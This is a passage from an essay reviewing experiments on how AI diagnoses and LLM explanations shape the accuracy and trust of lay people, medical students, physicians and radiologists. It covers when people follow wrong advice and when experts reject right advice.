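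The lay participants judged whether moles were cancerous. The AI was right about ten of the twelve moles each person saw. When it was right, the written explanations raised people's accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 points for a prediction alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for a prediction alone. A fluent explanation therefore made both right and wrong predictions more persuasive. At these rates, explained predictions give lay people better results on average than unexplained ones if the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, but they do more harm when the AI misses a melanoma.

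The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, with no medical history. Correct AI predictions helped them a great deal, while wrong ones changed their accuracy by about two points at most, which was not significant. Lead author Xu told Columbia DBMI in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can compare an explanation with what they know, whereas people with less experience may take the explanation as a reason to believe the answer.

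That may well be true, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. That is roughly their *q* in the formula above, compared with about 70 per cent for the lay people. If wrong advice had made both groups abandon half of their right answers, lay accuracy would have fallen by 35 percentage points and the physicians' by less than 6. With only two or three wrong predictions per physician, the study could easily have missed such a small fall.

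In the same study, 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians. The share who were "deferential", which Xu, Hu and colleagues define as being right only when the AI was right, was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians after adjustment. But a doctor who ignores the AI and gets a hard case wrong also fits this definition, so it measures skill as well as deference.

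The physicians' resistance also seemed to depend on whether they made their own diagnosis before reading the language model's explanation. The share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher among those who read the explanation first. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. They did on average, but the 8-point difference between predictions alone and written explanations was not significant. The written explanations did improve the physicians' calibration: the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

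### Which explanations help people catch errors

Kim and colleagues' experiment tested only one style of explanation, which made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several styles on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

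| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. The ranges appear because the researchers separated correct explanations from incorrect ones.

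Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists catch its mistakes. It seems to have done so compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, a format many doctors would regard as the careful one. The researchers suggest that such a list can look complete, so that a doctor stops thinking of other options. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis came mostly from right answers, because the model gave slightly more of them and radiologists accepted more.

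The comparison of wrong diagnoses also rests on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not all the same across formats. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct, the reasoning still had an advantage.

Step-by-step reasoning can also persuade people who can't check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates couldn't solve them. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Twenty-five people, chosen at random, saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw explanations, with a different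 kind for each group. One kind was the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
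| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues found that the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised both, and its effect on wrong answers was small enough that it could be due to chance. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces raise acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct.

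Palod and colleagues favour giving arguments on both sides. This produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with the full trace. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted could be chance. If the drop is real, two-sided arguments would suit questions where accepting a wrong answer is the greater danger, such as a drug dose, and the full trace would suit questions where rejecting a right answer does more harm.

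Participants were poor judges of whether a reasoning trace had helped them. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they didn't. But they judged answers correctly less often when they called the trace helpful (56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent).

Another remedy is to give the reader a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a new trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).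 The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. If the light accounted for most of the gain, other models had caught errors that trained doctors would otherwise have missed.

### When an expert can see the error

These results conflict less than they seem to. The doctors in Pakistan did well when the advice was sound, so planted errors could make them much less accurate. Wrong advice could only slightly reduce the accuracy of the primary care physicians in the dermatology study, because they rarely knew the diagnosis to begin with.

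Knowing the particular answer seems to matter more than general training. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve each problem before showing them the AI's answer. When the answer came with no explanation, participants who said they knew the solution judged it correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent, about chance, for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The first group is small and consists of students, but the same distinction applies within a profession. A cardiologist may know the starting dose of labetalol but have no firm opinion about a rare blood disease.

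Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI answers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. However, real systems err far less often, and the ratings had no consequences. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 orthopaedic doctors, was too small to settle whether senior doctors benefit less from AI.

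Even an expert can only use the facts at hand. The same review of medical education reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has improved doctors' work more reliably in cancer screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a suspicious spot the software marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

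Omissions are especially hard to see because they leave nothing on the screen to inspect. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71 per cent of certain cancers without AI, but only 39 per cent with an AI that failed to mark those cancers. The readers were trained to interpret the images and saw the same ones both times, but they apparently treated unmarked areas as safe. A diagnosis missing from a list of ten, or an exception missing from a legal answer, could have the same effect.

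The Denver architect knows that the building has twelve flats, information the model lacks, but she can't catch her error because she doesn't know that the limit is four. More years in practice might have taught her the limit, and she would have learned it by reading the statute. In principle, then, a citation can help most when a practitioner understands the case but lacks one fact.

The studies in this section varied whether the advice was right, how much explanation came with it and when people saw it, but none compared the same advice with and without citations. The nearest evidence is still Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians who gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one, but it didn't make that comparison either.

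### Experts who reject right advice

An expert who resists a tool's errors may also resist its correct answers. In the dermatology study, the AI was right in about 79 per cent of the physicians' cases, but with its help their first choice was right in only about 33 per cent. So in at least 46 per cent of cases, the physician, apparently out of caution, ranked another diagnosis above the AI's correct one. One of the physicians' three choices was right about 60 per cent of the time, so they often listed the AI's suggestion lower down.

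*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with written cases. Doctors scored a median of 74 per cent with conventional resources and 76 per cent when they also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors who used GPT-4 may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or prompted the model badly, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

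Studies of image-reading software, which doesn't use a language model, show the same reluctance among experienced doctors. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16 per cent of cases. Experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust the AI, and more confident than the others both when it was right and when it was wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of 223 dermatologists, found that they followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but relied mostly on themselves. By contrast, in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of less specialised staff, mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong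 recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

Whether experts' resistance does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* allows a rough test. Clinicians who looked at pictures of eardrums initially disagreed with the AI 499 times. Professors of otology then accepted its diagnosis in 66 per cent of their disagreements, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior residents. The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis 26 times and were right 11 of those times.

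As a group, the clinicians were good at judging when to accept the AI's diagnosis. The counts imply that they accepted at least 84 per cent of its right diagnoses and at most a third of its wrong ones. They ended up right in 412 of the 499 disagreements, or 83 per cent. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in between 76 and 90 per cent. The exact figure is unknown because the counts don't show how often both the clinician and the AI were wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the clinicians, even with a full view of the eardrum, did better than they would have by always following the AI.

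As tools get better, experts have to be more discerning to improve on their answers. Suppose an expert rejects 80 per cent of a tool's wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones, and always has the right answer when the tool is wrong. If the tool is right 70 per cent of the time, the expert corrects 24 wrong answers in every 100 and rejects 14 right ones. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, the expert corrects 8 and rejects 18. This count treats all mistakes as equally serious. A doctor may still be right to reject ten good suggestions about which test to order first if the same habit prevents one fivefold overdose of labetalol.
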